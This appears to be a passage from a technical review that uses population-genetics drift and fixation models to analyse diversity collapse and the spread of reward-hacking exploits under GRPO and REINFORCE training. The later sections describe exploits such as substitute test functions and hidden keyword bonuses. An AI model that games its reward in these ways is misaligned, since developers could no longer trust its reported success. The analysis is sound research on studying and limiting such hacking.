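The theorem's conclusion is false for REINFORCE in the limiting case with two good options and no bad one. The expected change in the log-odds between the two options is then exactly zero, and each step is bounded, so the log-odds must either converge to a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. They can't converge, because the updates don't shrink to zero at any finite log-odds. Each option therefore becomes the more probable one infinitely often. The policy still spends a growing share of its time almost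 entirely on one option or the other, so it would look collapsed at a randomly chosen late step, even though no collapse is permanent.

Separate logits give a different result from PBIL because an option that isn't being sampled loses probability more slowly. In PBIL, its probability falls geometrically, so it may never be sampled again. With separate logits, the decline slows as the option becomes rare. Its probability falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so the expected number of times it will be sampled again is infinite.

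For GRPO, the proof also wrongly assumes that the noise stays above some minimum. It calculates the noise for groups that contain both successes and failures but leaves out the probability of getting such a group, which goes to zero as the probability of the bad option does.

#### Rich-get-richer effects in the mean update

Collapse under GRPO can still happen for a reason other than noise. With a plain softmax update, the average change in a good answer's logit is proportional to its current probability, so the likelier of two equally good answers gains on the other. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give the average change in the log-ratio of two correct answers as

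η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer, K is the number of rollouts, and π₁ and π₂ are the answers' probabilities. The factor K appears because they add up the rollouts' contributions instead of averaging them. Rad and colleagues find the same effect in their noise-free equations: among the correct ways of solving a prompt, the one with the highest initial probability eventually takes over.

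Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a different conclusion for GRPO because they use the natural-gradient form, in which equal rewards leave the ratio of two correct answers unchanged on average. They therefore attribute any collapse among correct answers to sampling noise. The two explanations imply different outcomes when training is repeated with different seeds. If the mean update drives the collapse, most runs should end with the answer that was most likely at the start. If genetic drift alone drives it, an answer that starts with 30% of the probability on correct answers would win about 30% of the runs that reach fixation.

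If the answers start with equal probabilities, the mean softmax update favours neither, so only noise can make one more likely than the other. Lochab and colleagues prove that a finite batch will eventually contain unequal counts. This happens quickly, because 16 successful rollouts split evenly between two equally likely answers only 20% of the time. In their small simulation with equal initial probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever correct answer happened to be ahead, so the answer it ended up favouring was arbitrary.

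Noise chooses the winner in such a run, but it doesn't set the pace. For two equal answers, linearising the softmax update gives a typical time of

ln(B/(ηA⁺)) / (ηA⁺S)

steps before their log-ratio reaches about 1, with the update averaged over B rollouts. If the success rate stayed at one half, with normalised advantages and η = 0.1, this would take about 143 steps with 128 rollouts and 157 steps with 256. Under pure genetic drift, doubling the batch would double the time. Measuring the time to collapse at several batch sizes would therefore help to tell the two mechanisms apart.

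#### The Pólya urn comparison

Lochab and colleagues compare on-policy sampling to a Pólya urn. The standard urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour, then repeats this many times. An early run of red makes later red draws more likely, just as a batch with many answers of one type makes that type more likely in the next batch.

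The comparison with a Pólya urn explains why identical starting points can lead to very different outcomes, but the urn does not collapse to one colour. The red share settles at a random value, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The expected share never changes, so an early lead persists but does not grow on average. The urn settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total, whereas PBIL's steps remain a fixed fraction ρ, so its noise continues until one value has taken over.

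If training removes the failures, the advantages of correct answers shrink towards zero, so natural-gradient GRPO resembles the urn in this respect. The plain softmax update adds a systematic bias towards the more probable behaviour, which the standard urn lacks.

Lochab and colleagues also describe the loss of a rare correct answer as irreversible once its probability π is far below 1/K, because most groups of K answers then don't contain it. However, the expected wait for it to appear is about 1/(Kπ) groups, which is long but finite. If its probability stayed at 0.1%, it would appear in about one of every 63 groups of 16.

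#### Experiments on loss of diversity

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar test collapse in Appendix J of their paper, using a simulation with 12 possible answers. Eight are correct and belong to three strategies, and four are incorrect. They ran each setting with five seeds for 5,000 steps and counted a run as fixed when, after smoothing, one answer had at least 75% of the probability and its strategy had at least 90%. GRPO's median time to fixation was about 4,700 steps with a batch of 16, while no run reached fixation with a batch of 64.

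Genetic drift predicts this direction. If the time is proportional to batch size, the median for 64 rollouts would be about 19,000 steps, which is beyond the end of the experiment. The result doesn't confirm proportionality, though, since any median above 5,000 steps would have given the same result.

The source of the noise is also unclear. The main update rule in the appendix gives every correct answer a fitness of 1 regardless of which answers are in the batch, so the ratios between correct answers would never change at random. The reported fixation must therefore involve sampling that this rule leaves out, perhaps the sampling in the appendix's second version of GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers.

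If the noise were as large as in the paper's diffusion equation, N_e would be about 710 for a batch of 16 and the stated step size of 0.15. The average time to complete fixation would then be at most 2N_e, or roughly 1,400 steps, whatever the starting proportions. The observed time was 4,700 steps, which suggests that the noise was weaker. Subtracting the average reward would weaken it, but the sampled version's learning rate was calibrated separately, so the comparison is only rough.

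For real language models, researchers usually measure diversity with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Dang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with PPO on school mathematics problems and found that pass@1 kept improving while pass@k for larger k could fall. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give more weight to the rarer correct answers in a group. This improved pass@k across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while pass@1 remained competitive. On a set of competition problems, pass@64 rose by up to 10 percentage points.

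These results show that the model's answers become less varied and that rewarding rarer solutions counteracts this. They don't show how much of the loss of variety is due to genetic drift, because the mean update of a softmax policy would also reduce pass@k. Pass@k can also fall without any competition between correct answers, if training makes the model more confident in wrong answers to some problems.

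A penalty for departing from the initial policy counteracts both mechanisms. Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with this penalty converges, the good options end up in the same proportions relative to one another as at the start. In population genetics, steady immigration from a large, unchanging population has a similar effect because it keeps reintroducing types that chance would otherwise remove.

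### Rewards that carry no information

A reward that is unrelated to the answer also makes all behaviours neutral at once. Rad and colleagues study this with a reward checker that sometimes rejects correct answers and sometimes accepts incorrect ones. They define J as the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often.

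They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming tasks for two epochs while adding artificial errors to the rewards. As their equations predict, accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The curves are averages over several runs.

At J = 0, their noise-free equations leave every probability unchanged. In a real run, the probabilities can still move at random, by an amount that J alone doesn't determine. A checker that accepts everything has J = 0 and causes no noise, since all answers earn the same reward. A checker that accepts half of all answers at random also has J = 0, but most groups then contain both rewards, so the normalised advantages have a mean square close to 1, which gives N_e ≈ B/h².

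With B = 128 and h = 0.1, a behaviour that starts at 50% would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after 200 steps of such random rewards. Average accuracy can hide most of this drift. If the success rates on 100 problems drifted independently, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A flat accuracy curve at J = 0 is therefore good evidence that the mean update is zero, but weak evidence that individual behaviours don't drift. Measuring that drift would require comparing the same problem and the same solution method across seeds.

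Random rewards can still produce a systematic change through other parts of the algorithm, but dividing by the group's standard deviation only changes the size of the noise. If the rewards are independent of the answers, so are the normalised advantages. The average of A ∇ log π is then the average of A times the average of ∇ log π, which is zero.

Clipping, by contrast, can favour tokens that were already likely, even if positive and negative advantages are equally common. GRPO implementations often make several updates from one batch and use clipping to stop rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. With the common limit of 20%, a positive advantage can raise a token's probability from 0.10 to about 0.12 before clipping stops it. A token that starts at 0.90 can never reach its limit of 1.08, so clipping never blocks increases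 in its probability, though it does block decreases below 0.72.

Repeating the run with different seeds can separate the clipping bias from sampling noise. Unbiased noise should raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others, so the average change should be near zero. Clipping should move most runs towards the model's existing habits, which improves accuracy if those habits are good and reduces it if not. With only one run, or even two that go in opposite directions, we can't tell how much the bias and the noise each contribute. Making a single update per batch would remove the clipping bias but not the sampling noise, because no probability has moved yet when the algorithm calculates that update.

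## What sets the strength of selection for an exploit

An exploit gains probability because other answers earn less reward. In Deng and colleagues' programming environment, an exploit earns as much as an honest solution, so it is neutral relative to honest solutions and selection favours it only over failures. Its selection coefficient therefore depends on how often the model fails, which varies from prompt to prompt.

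### Easy and hard prompts

Rescale the rewards so that a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Every success in a large group then has an advantage of 1 − S if the algorithm only subtracts the average, where S is again the total probability of success, here counting both exploits and honest solutions. Under a natural-gradient update, the exploit's probability p then rises on average by hp(1 − S) per step. For a rare exploit this means

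s = h(1 − S)

Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of the answers on each of two prompts. On the easy prompt, 90% of answers are honest solutions and 9.9% are failures, so s = 0.099h. On the hard prompt, 1% are honest solutions and 98.9% are failures, so s = 0.989h. The exploit earns the same reward on both prompts, but selection is ten times stronger on the hard one. With h = 0.1 and a constant S, the exploit's probability would double in about 70 steps on the easy prompt and 7 on the hard one.

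Honest solutions grow at the same rate as the exploit, so the exploit's expected share of the successes does not change. Once training has removed the failures, exploits would on average make up 0.11% of answers to the easy prompt and 9% of answers to the hard one. They would reach 100% only on a prompt that the model never solves honestly.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, derive the same neutrality for a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy. If the algorithm has the reward of every correct answer, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. These gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, and so don't change the paper's own measure of diversity, although the paper counts them as a cause of lost diversity. Their other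 result implies that rarer correct answers are at a disadvantage when the algorithm has rewards only for a sample of answers, because they are less likely to be in the sample and so less likely to gain.

Neutrality also fails under a plain softmax update, where common successes gain on rare ones. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour's share of the successes grows if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares, so an exploit competing with a single honest method needs more than half of the successes to gain on it. If the honest answers divide evenly among 50 methods, an exploit with 5% of the successes gains share, because the squares add up to only 0.021.

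### Exploits that work on many prompts

*Steering RL Training* reports an exploit that spread from 0.09% of answers to 79%. Neutrality would make this hard to explain if prompts were independent, but they all share the same model. Writing a substitute test function works in much the same way on every programming problem, while the honest solution to one problem may help little with the next.

As an extreme case, suppose that half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, with the numbers above, and that what the model learns about the exploit transfers fully between prompts but honest solutions don't transfer at all. The exploit's log-odds then rise on every prompt by the average of the two rates, 0.54h per step, while honest solutions to the easy prompts gain only 0.10h. With h = 0.1, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions on the easy prompts would double about every 16 steps, although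 the exploit earns no more reward there. Hard prompts can thus cause an exploit to displace honest solutions on easy ones.

Transfer this strong occurs in small models. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models on text puzzles with nine rules. Under one rule, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but in a few puzzles the key never works and the model must switch to another tool after some failures. In 210 runs, switching was rare at the start. The model learned to switch on none of the rules in 138 of these runs, on all nine in 53, and on some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Switching is a legitimate skill, but an exploit that works the same way everywhere could transfer similarly.

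Deng and colleagues found that ordering prompts from easy to hard led to earlier onset than many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering groups the hard prompts late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with exploits. This explanation fits the formula for s, but they did not test it separately.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's normalisation makes selection on hard prompts stronger still. In a group of G rollouts with one success, the average reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G−1)/G. The success exceeds the average by (G−1)/G, so its advantage is

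((G−1)/G) / (√(G−1)/G) = √(G−1)

If an exploit is the only success in its group, its advantage is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. If a group of 16 contains one exploit, 14 honest solutions and one failure, the exploit's advantage is only 0.26. If the other 15 rollouts are all honest solutions, its advantage is zero.

Suppose an exploit has probability 0.001 on a prompt where all other answers fail. A group of 16 rollouts contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, and a group of 64 with probability 6.2%. Because the update averages over the group, a lone exploit adds h√(G−1)/G to its own probability, which is 0.24h in the smaller group and 0.12h in the larger one. The push is about half as large in the larger group but happens almost four times as often. The expected push is close to hp√(G−1), so quadrupling the group from 16 to 64 doubles the strength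 of selection, from 0.0039h to 0.0078h.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for any number of successes. If k of G rollouts succeed, the update equals √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and that of the failures. Without the division by the standard deviation, the first factor is squared. Averaging over k gives the exploit's selection coefficient for each type of prompt, shown here as a multiple of h:

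| Prompt (exploit probability 0.1%) | No division, G = 16 | No division, G = 64 | With division, G = 16 | With division, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 90% honest solutions | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Hard: 1% honest solutions | 0.93 | 0.97 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| No honest solutions | 0.94 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

With the division, selection is 13 times stronger on the hard prompt than on the easy one for groups of 16, and 20 times stronger for groups of 64. Group size matters little on the easy prompt because almost every group contains successes. Without the division, group size matters little on any of the prompts.

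Most groups on the hard prompts have no effect, with or without the division, because all their rollouts earn the same reward. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability of this as Sᴳ + (1−S)ᴳ, which is 66% for a success rate of 5% and groups of 8, and 84% for the hard prompt in the table and groups of 16. The exploit grows there through occasional large pushes.

Bay and Yearick also simulated 6,000 independent prompts, each with a single parameter. They took the initial success rates from a language model's results on a large set of mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of 8, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation modeled honest successes, but the same arithmetic applies to exploits. Part of the difference may be due to larger steps in general, because the division at least doubles every nonzero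 update.

### Rollouts per prompt and prompts per step

The two factors of the batch size, prompts per step and rollouts per prompt, have different effects. For a rare exploit on prompts where everything else fails, the mean squared advantage v is about G − 1 with the division. The formula N_e = B/(h²v) then gives approximately

N_e = (prompts per step)/h²

The number of rollouts per prompt drops out. A larger group averages over more rollouts, but the exploit's advantage is also larger, and the two effects on the noise cancel. The table shows what happens when a batch of 256 rollouts grows to 1,024, with h = 0.1:

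| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | s, with division | N_e, with division | N_e s, with division | s, no division | N_e s, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.39 | 1,700 | 660 | 0.094 | 2,700 |
| 16 × 64 | 0.79 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 0.098 | 10,400 |
| 64 × 16 | 0.39 | 6,800 | 2,600 | 0.094 | 10,900 |

With the division, more rollouts per prompt strengthen selection and leave the noise in each step about the same. More prompts per step reduce the noise without changing selection. Without the division, both changes reduce the noise by a similar amount and hardly affect selection, so the effect depends on the total number of rollouts.

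For a lone success, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying h by √(G−1). Increasing the group size without lowering the learning rate therefore also speeds up training on rare successes, including exploits. In the GRPO runs of Deng and colleagues, more rollouts per prompt could bring earlier onset, which they attribute to a higher chance of discovering the exploit. Their larger groups also made the whole batch larger, so separating the effects of group size and batch size would require a comparison with runs that used more prompts instead.

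### Experiments on group size and rare successes

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the group size while keeping the total number of attempts fixed, mostly without the division. When the models switched tools relatively often at the start, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The mean update can't explain this decline, since without the division it barely depends on group size.

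The best predictor was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, calculated before training. The chance was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. Larger groups meant fewer puzzles, and only about 5% of puzzles required switching. A run with groups of 256 used 400 puzzles, so switching could be rewarded on about 20 of them.

A second success in the same group adds little, and the likelier reason is that something limited the length of each step. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues instead say that the group already points towards switching, but without the division, two successes in a group of 64 push almost twice as far as one. They used the Adam optimizer and clipped very long gradients, and all of their alternative training recipes kept at least one of these. If step length was limited, ten successes in one step would move the model less than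 ten successes in separate steps.

Runs with the division needed about 1.5 times as many successful groups, although the √(G−1) calculation suggests that the division should help rare successes spread. This may be because the division also magnifies lone failures. The usual tool works in most puzzles, so a model that switches tools may be the only one in its group to fail. An exploit that always earns the reward would not incur this penalty.

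Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing a particular rare success. If a behaviour has probability τ and the total success rate is S, the probability is

(1−τ)ᴳ − (S−τ)ᴳ − (1−S)ᴳ

For S = 50% and τ = 5%, this probability is 45% with 2 rollouts, 71% with 4, 66% with 8 and 19% with 32. It is lower for very small groups because they often have no effect on the model, and for large groups because they usually contain the rare behaviour. For the exploit above and groups of 16, it is 80% on the easy prompt and 15% on the hard one. In the natural-gradient model, such a group raises the probability of honest solutions and leaves the exploit's probability unchanged. On average, the exploit's larger relative gains when it does appear make up for this.

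When Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, pass@256 was 75.0% with 2 rollouts per prompt, 64.1% with 8 and 70.1% with 32. Correct answers that were rare before training also lost the most probability with 8 rollouts. This resembles the formula's pattern, but the formula doesn't predict which number of rollouts is worst in a real model.

Their remedy gives less weight to groups with many successes, which raised pass@256 to 70.3% with 8 rollouts. Because the weight depends only on how many answers earned the reward, it would favour a rare exploit on a hard prompt just as it favours a rare honest solution.

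### The planted-keyword experiments

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a direct test of how the intended task affects an exploit. The company, which develops software for reinforcement learning, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write short texts that satisfied rules such as "no commas" and "exactly 5 sentences". The reward also included a hidden bonus for a keyword such as "silver", which the prompt never mentioned:

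reward = (1 − w) · visible score + w · keyword bonus

Here w is the weight of the bonus. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. How common the keyword was before training affected the speed at which it spread. In the difficulty experiments, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the keyword bonus the same and changed only the calculation of the visible score:

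| Requirement for the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps to 50% keyword use |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The keyword spread most slowly when the model could still improve its visible score. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between gradients, because each update carries little information and a task that the model can still improve on takes up most of it. In another run, a rule against the letter "v" made the keyword, "silver", incompatible with a perfect visible score, yet the model used it more. Prime Intellect attributes this to the rule limiting how far the visible score could rise.

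The keyword adds w to the reward of any text, so success at the visible task doesn't make the keyword neutral. In the programming environment, by contrast, an exploit earns nothing extra if the program is already correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation would still produce the observed pattern. If w is 0.3 and one of 16 texts contains the keyword, that text has an advantage of 3.9 when all the visible scores are equal. Its advantage falls to about 2.2 when the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the text is otherwise average.

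But these runs may not have used the division. According to Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, the company's training software by default subtracts the group average and does not divide, and the report on the experiments does not mention changing this. If the runs used the default, the keyword's average advantage would be the same in all five settings, and the differences would need another cause, such as an optimizer that limits the total length of a step, so that progress on the visible task leaves less of the step for learning the keyword.

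Chance could also explain much of the pattern, because Prime Intellect gives one result per setting, apparently from a single run. When every visible score is 1, the two scoring rules give identical advantages, so the runs that took 47 and 51 steps are in effect repeats of one experiment. A run whose visible score is always 0 would also have those advantages, yet it took 38 steps. These three runs differ by up to 13 steps, and the two runs whose score could improve differ by 19, while the gap between the two sets is only 7.

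## When a sampled exploit is lost, stalled or amplified

An exploit with a positive selection coefficient can still fail to spread. In population genetics, chance eliminates most new beneficial variants because each one starts out rare. A simple formula gives the probability that a variant survives, and we can apply it to a natural-gradient update once we know the update's effective population size. This probability depends heavily on the baseline.

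### The probability of fixation

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the formula from the mean and variance of the change in frequency. Let u(p) be the probability that a type with frequency p eventually becomes fixed. One step later the frequency is p + δ and the probability of fixation is u(p + δ). Averaged over all possible values of δ, this must equal u(p), since the average already takes every possible next step into account. For small steps, this condition becomes

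M · u′(p) + (V/2) · u″(p) = 0

where M and V are the mean and variance of δ. For the natural-gradient update, M = s · p(1−p) and V = p(1−p)/N_e. The factor p(1−p) cancels, leaving

u″(p) = −2N_e s · u′(p)

The slope of u is therefore proportional to exp(−2N_e s p). A type with frequency 0 can't become fixed and one with frequency 1 already is, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. For a starting frequency p₀, this gives

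u(p₀) = (1 − exp(−2N_e s p₀)) / (1 − exp(−2N_e s))

Kimura's version has 4 in place of 2 because it describes organisms with two copies of each gene. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* includes a factor for the number of copies in the exponent, and setting that factor to one gives the formula above.

If s is close to zero, u(p₀) is close to p₀, the fixation probability of a neutral type. In a large population, a single copy with a 5% advantage becomes fixed with probability 9.5%, or roughly 2s, and is lost by chance about nine times in ten.

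When N_e s is large, the denominator is close to one and the probability of loss is approximately

exp(−2N_e s p₀) = exp(−2BΔp₀/(hv))

A type is safe from loss by drift if its effective number of starting copies, N_e p₀, is much larger than 1/(2s).

### The effect of a baseline

Suppose that an exploit earns a reward of 1.1, every other answer earns 1.0, and the algorithm subtracts no baseline. Let the batch size be 128 and the exploit's initial probability 0.16%, which are also the values for the rarest keyword in the experiments of Prime Intellect. The reward gap Δ is 0.1. Because the exploit is rare, v is close to the square of its own advantage, 1.21. The formula then gives:

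| h | N_e | Effective copies at the start | s | Probability of fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 420 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 42,000 | 68 | 0.005 | 49% |
| 0.005 | 4,200,000 | 6,800 | 0.0005 | 99.9% |

Reducing h by a factor of ten makes selection ten times weaker but the effective number of copies a hundred times larger. The exploit is therefore more likely to reach fixation eventually, but it takes longer. On its average path, it would reach 50% in about 130 steps with h = 0.5 and about 13,000 steps with h = 0.005. A run of a few hundred steps with h = 0.005 would end long before either fixation or loss.

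The diffusion approximation is questionable at h = 0.5, because one sampled exploit adds 0.0043 to a probability of 0.0016, but a calculation that follows these jumps individually gives nearly the same results (7%, 51% and 99.9%). The exploit is often lost because, without a baseline, every ordinary answer has an advantage of 1, so a batch of ordinary answers makes ordinary answers more likely. With h = 0.5, each batch without an exploit halves the exploit's probability, and in about two thirds of runs the exploit would never appear.

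Subtracting a baseline of 1.0 from every reward leaves the reward gap at 0.1, so selection is as strong as before. But the exploit's advantage falls from 1.1 to 0.1, and v falls from 1.21 to 0.01, which makes N_e about 120 times larger. For h = 0.5, the formula now gives a 0.03% probability of loss.

Even this predicted chance of loss is too high. Ordinary answers now have an advantage of exactly zero, so they don't change the policy, and every sampled exploit raises the exploit's probability, so that probability can never fall. The formula still predicts some losses because it uses only the mean and variance of each step, and a diffusion with the same mean and variance can move down as well as up.

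*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that variance alone doesn't determine the outcome. It compared two baselines with the same variance, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one equally far below it. With the lower baseline, most sampled actions had a positive advantage, so sampling an action usually made it more likely, and some runs settled on an inferior action. With the higher baseline, all runs found the best action.

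Their simplest example has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 and a natural-gradient update from one action at a time. Both actions therefore have positive advantages, 2 and 1. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the policy became stuck on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs. The failure rate rose with step size, as Kimura's formula predicts. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents these failures, because taking the better action then raises its probability and taking the worse action lowers its probability.

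The comparison of the two equal-variance baselines used a problem closer to that of a rare exploit. Three actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best one started with a probability of only 0.6%. Chung and colleagues also tried two other baselines on this problem. With the minimum-variance baseline, some of the 15 runs ended on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 ended on the best action when the baseline was the policy's current average reward. The average works well because it rises as the policy improves. Once the policy almost always takes the action worth 0.7, the average is close to 0.7, so taking that action again changes almost nothing.

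### A policy remembers what a batch missed

In GRPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero, which simplifies the natural-gradient update. The term with p in the sum Σ Aᵢ(xᵢ − p) is p times the sum of all advantages, which is zero. What remains is

p′ − p = h · (1/B) · Σ Aᵢxᵢ

Since xᵢ is zero for everything except exploits, only the exploits' own advantages matter. If a batch contains no exploit, the exploit's probability stays the same. This also holds with many competing behaviours, or when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation.

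Training differs from the Wright–Fisher model mainly in that an exploit missing from one batch can still be sampled later, whereas a type that misses one generation in the model is gone. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* gives the chance that a word with frequency p is absent from M sampled words as (1−p)^M, which is 81% for a frequency of 0.16% and 128 samples. An exploit with that frequency is also absent from 81% of 128-sample batches, but with a group-average baseline those batches leave its frequency unchanged, and it first appears after 5.4 batches on average.

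The no-baseline update lies between these two cases. It has a memory, but each batch without an exploit erases a fraction h of it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reviews an earlier proof of a corresponding result for natural-gradient updates based on one action at a time. Without a baseline, a run of inferior actions makes the probability of all other actions shrink exponentially. The policy therefore has a nonzero probability of repeating inferior actions forever, even if each reward is exactly the average for the action taken.

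The same paper proves that when the policy's average reward is used as a baseline, with probability 1 the best action's probability stays above some positive value. Each update changes only the sampled action's logit. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the paper attributes the improvement to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

The proof for noisy rewards also requires the learning rate to be proportional to the probability of the action just taken. Otherwise rare actions would cause very large jumps, because the paper applies the natural gradient to the logits, where the change after sampling an action is proportional to 1/p. The formula for p′ − p above is the small-step version and gives much smaller jumps for rare behaviours.

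### What can still push an exploit down

An exploit's probability is guaranteed never to fall only if every attempt at the exploit scores above its group's average. An attempt might fail because the substitute test function contains a syntax error or because the reward checker catches it. A failed attempt has a negative advantage and directly lowers the exploit's probability.

Suppose exploits succeed 60% of the time and other answers 50% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and the average subtracted. The reward gap is again 0.1, but v is now 0.25 because the exploit's advantage is either 0.5 or −0.5. For B = 128 and p₀ = 0.16%, Kimura's formula gives a fixation probability of 28% for h = 0.5 and 96% for h = 0.05. The 28% figure is rough because a single failed attempt would subtract more than the exploit's entire initial probability. An unreliable exploit can thus disappear by chance despite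 the baseline, especially if h is large. If honest solutions succeed more often than exploits, as they might on easy prompts, selection also works against the exploit.

Differences between batches add another kind of noise. A batch of hard prompts may favour the exploit and a batch of easy ones may not, so s varies from step to step. Kimura shows that such variation can eliminate a favourable gene even in an infinitely large population, but only if the variance of s is more than twice its mean. In training, the mean of s is hΔ, and its variance is h² times the variance of the reward gap across batches. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the gap can't exceed 1, so the exploit can be lost this way only if h is larger than 2Δ. With an average gap of 0.1, this can't happen for h below 0.2 if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

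In a neural network, all behaviours share the same parameters, so a batch without exploits can still change the exploit's probability. For example, when Prime Intellect rewarded a small model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, nine other words that it tracked changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, although none of them earned a reward. "Iron" gained 20 points and "seven" gained 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that the model switched from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories, in which a weekday fits better.

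An exploit could become more or less likely in the same way, depending on which rewarded answers resemble it. Rewarding "copper" had almost no effect on other words, apparently because copper objects fit the original stories. Side effects therefore depend on how much else the model must change to earn the reward.

Renormalisation has a smaller but more predictable effect when each behaviour has its own logit. If the advantages sum to zero, an unsampled exploit's logit stays the same, but its probability still depends on the other logits because all probabilities must sum to one. Suppose one update raises the logit of honest solutions by a small amount δ and lowers that of failures by δ. If honest solutions make up 90% of answers, the exploit's probability falls by a fraction 0.8δ. If they make up 30%, it rises by a fraction 0.4δ.

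Finally, many training runs penalise departure from the initial policy. In the equations of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, this penalty lowers a behaviour's fitness by β · log(p/p_initial), where β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero while an exploit is at its initial probability. It grows as the exploit spreads, and cancels the reward gap Δ once the log-odds have risen by Δ/β. For Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, an exploit that starts at 0.16% would stop at about 1.2%. For β = 0.01, it would reach 97%. The penalty can therefore keep an exploit rare but doesn't remove it. If chance pushes the exploit below its initial probability, the penalty pushes it back up.

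### Stalling under the plain softmax update

With a plain softmax update, a rare behaviour is in little danger of disappearing, but it also spreads very slowly. For two behaviours with one logit between them, one update changes the exploit's log-odds by

mean = ηΔ · p(1−p)

variance = η²v · p(1−p)/B

Both contain the same factor p(1−p). If the exploit becomes rarer, growth and noise slow down together, as if someone had slowed the clock. Apart from this changing speed, the log-odds follow a random walk with a constant upward trend. The chance that such a walk ever falls by an amount D below its starting point is

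exp(−2BΔD/(ηv))

We need η here because the effective step of a softmax update, h = η · p(1−p), changes with p. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) finds the same structure in a model with two actions and one logit per action, where the mean and variance of the log-odds are both proportional to p(1−p).

The starting probability doesn't appear in the formula for the softmax update, so the odds of an exploit that starts at 0.001% are no more likely to halve than those of one that starts at 1%. Under the natural-gradient update, if an exploit starts ten times rarer, the exponent is a tenth as large and the exploit is much more likely to be lost.

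In the earlier no-baseline example, setting η = 2 gives both updates the same effective step, 0.5, when p is one half.

| | Natural gradient, h = 0.5 | Plain softmax, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss | 93% | practically none |
| Chance that the odds ever halve | high | 0.07% |
| Steps to 50% on the average path | 130 | 3,200 |
| Average probability after 200 steps, if noise is ignored | above 90% | 0.17% |

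After 200 softmax steps, the exploit's probability would have risen on average from 0.16% to 0.17%, and noise would give it a standard deviation of about 11% of its value. The exploit stalls in a run of this length, even though selection favours it and almost nothing can remove it.

Several convergence theorems establish the same fact in the limit of infinite time. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with probability one, softmax policy gradient with one sampled action per update eventually finds the best action. This holds for any constant learning rate, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. The proof relies on the slow decline described earlier for separate logits, which prevents the policy from taking only one action forever. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove convergence at any constant learning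 rate for the diffusion version.

These theorems don't bound the waiting time, which depends strongly on the learning rate. If an exploit's log-odds fall by D, its growth slows by a factor of about e^D. The chance of such a fall is exp(−cD), where c = 2BΔ/(ηv). Severe delays are rare enough that the average delay stays finite if c is above 1, but a few extremely slow runs dominate the average if c is below 1.

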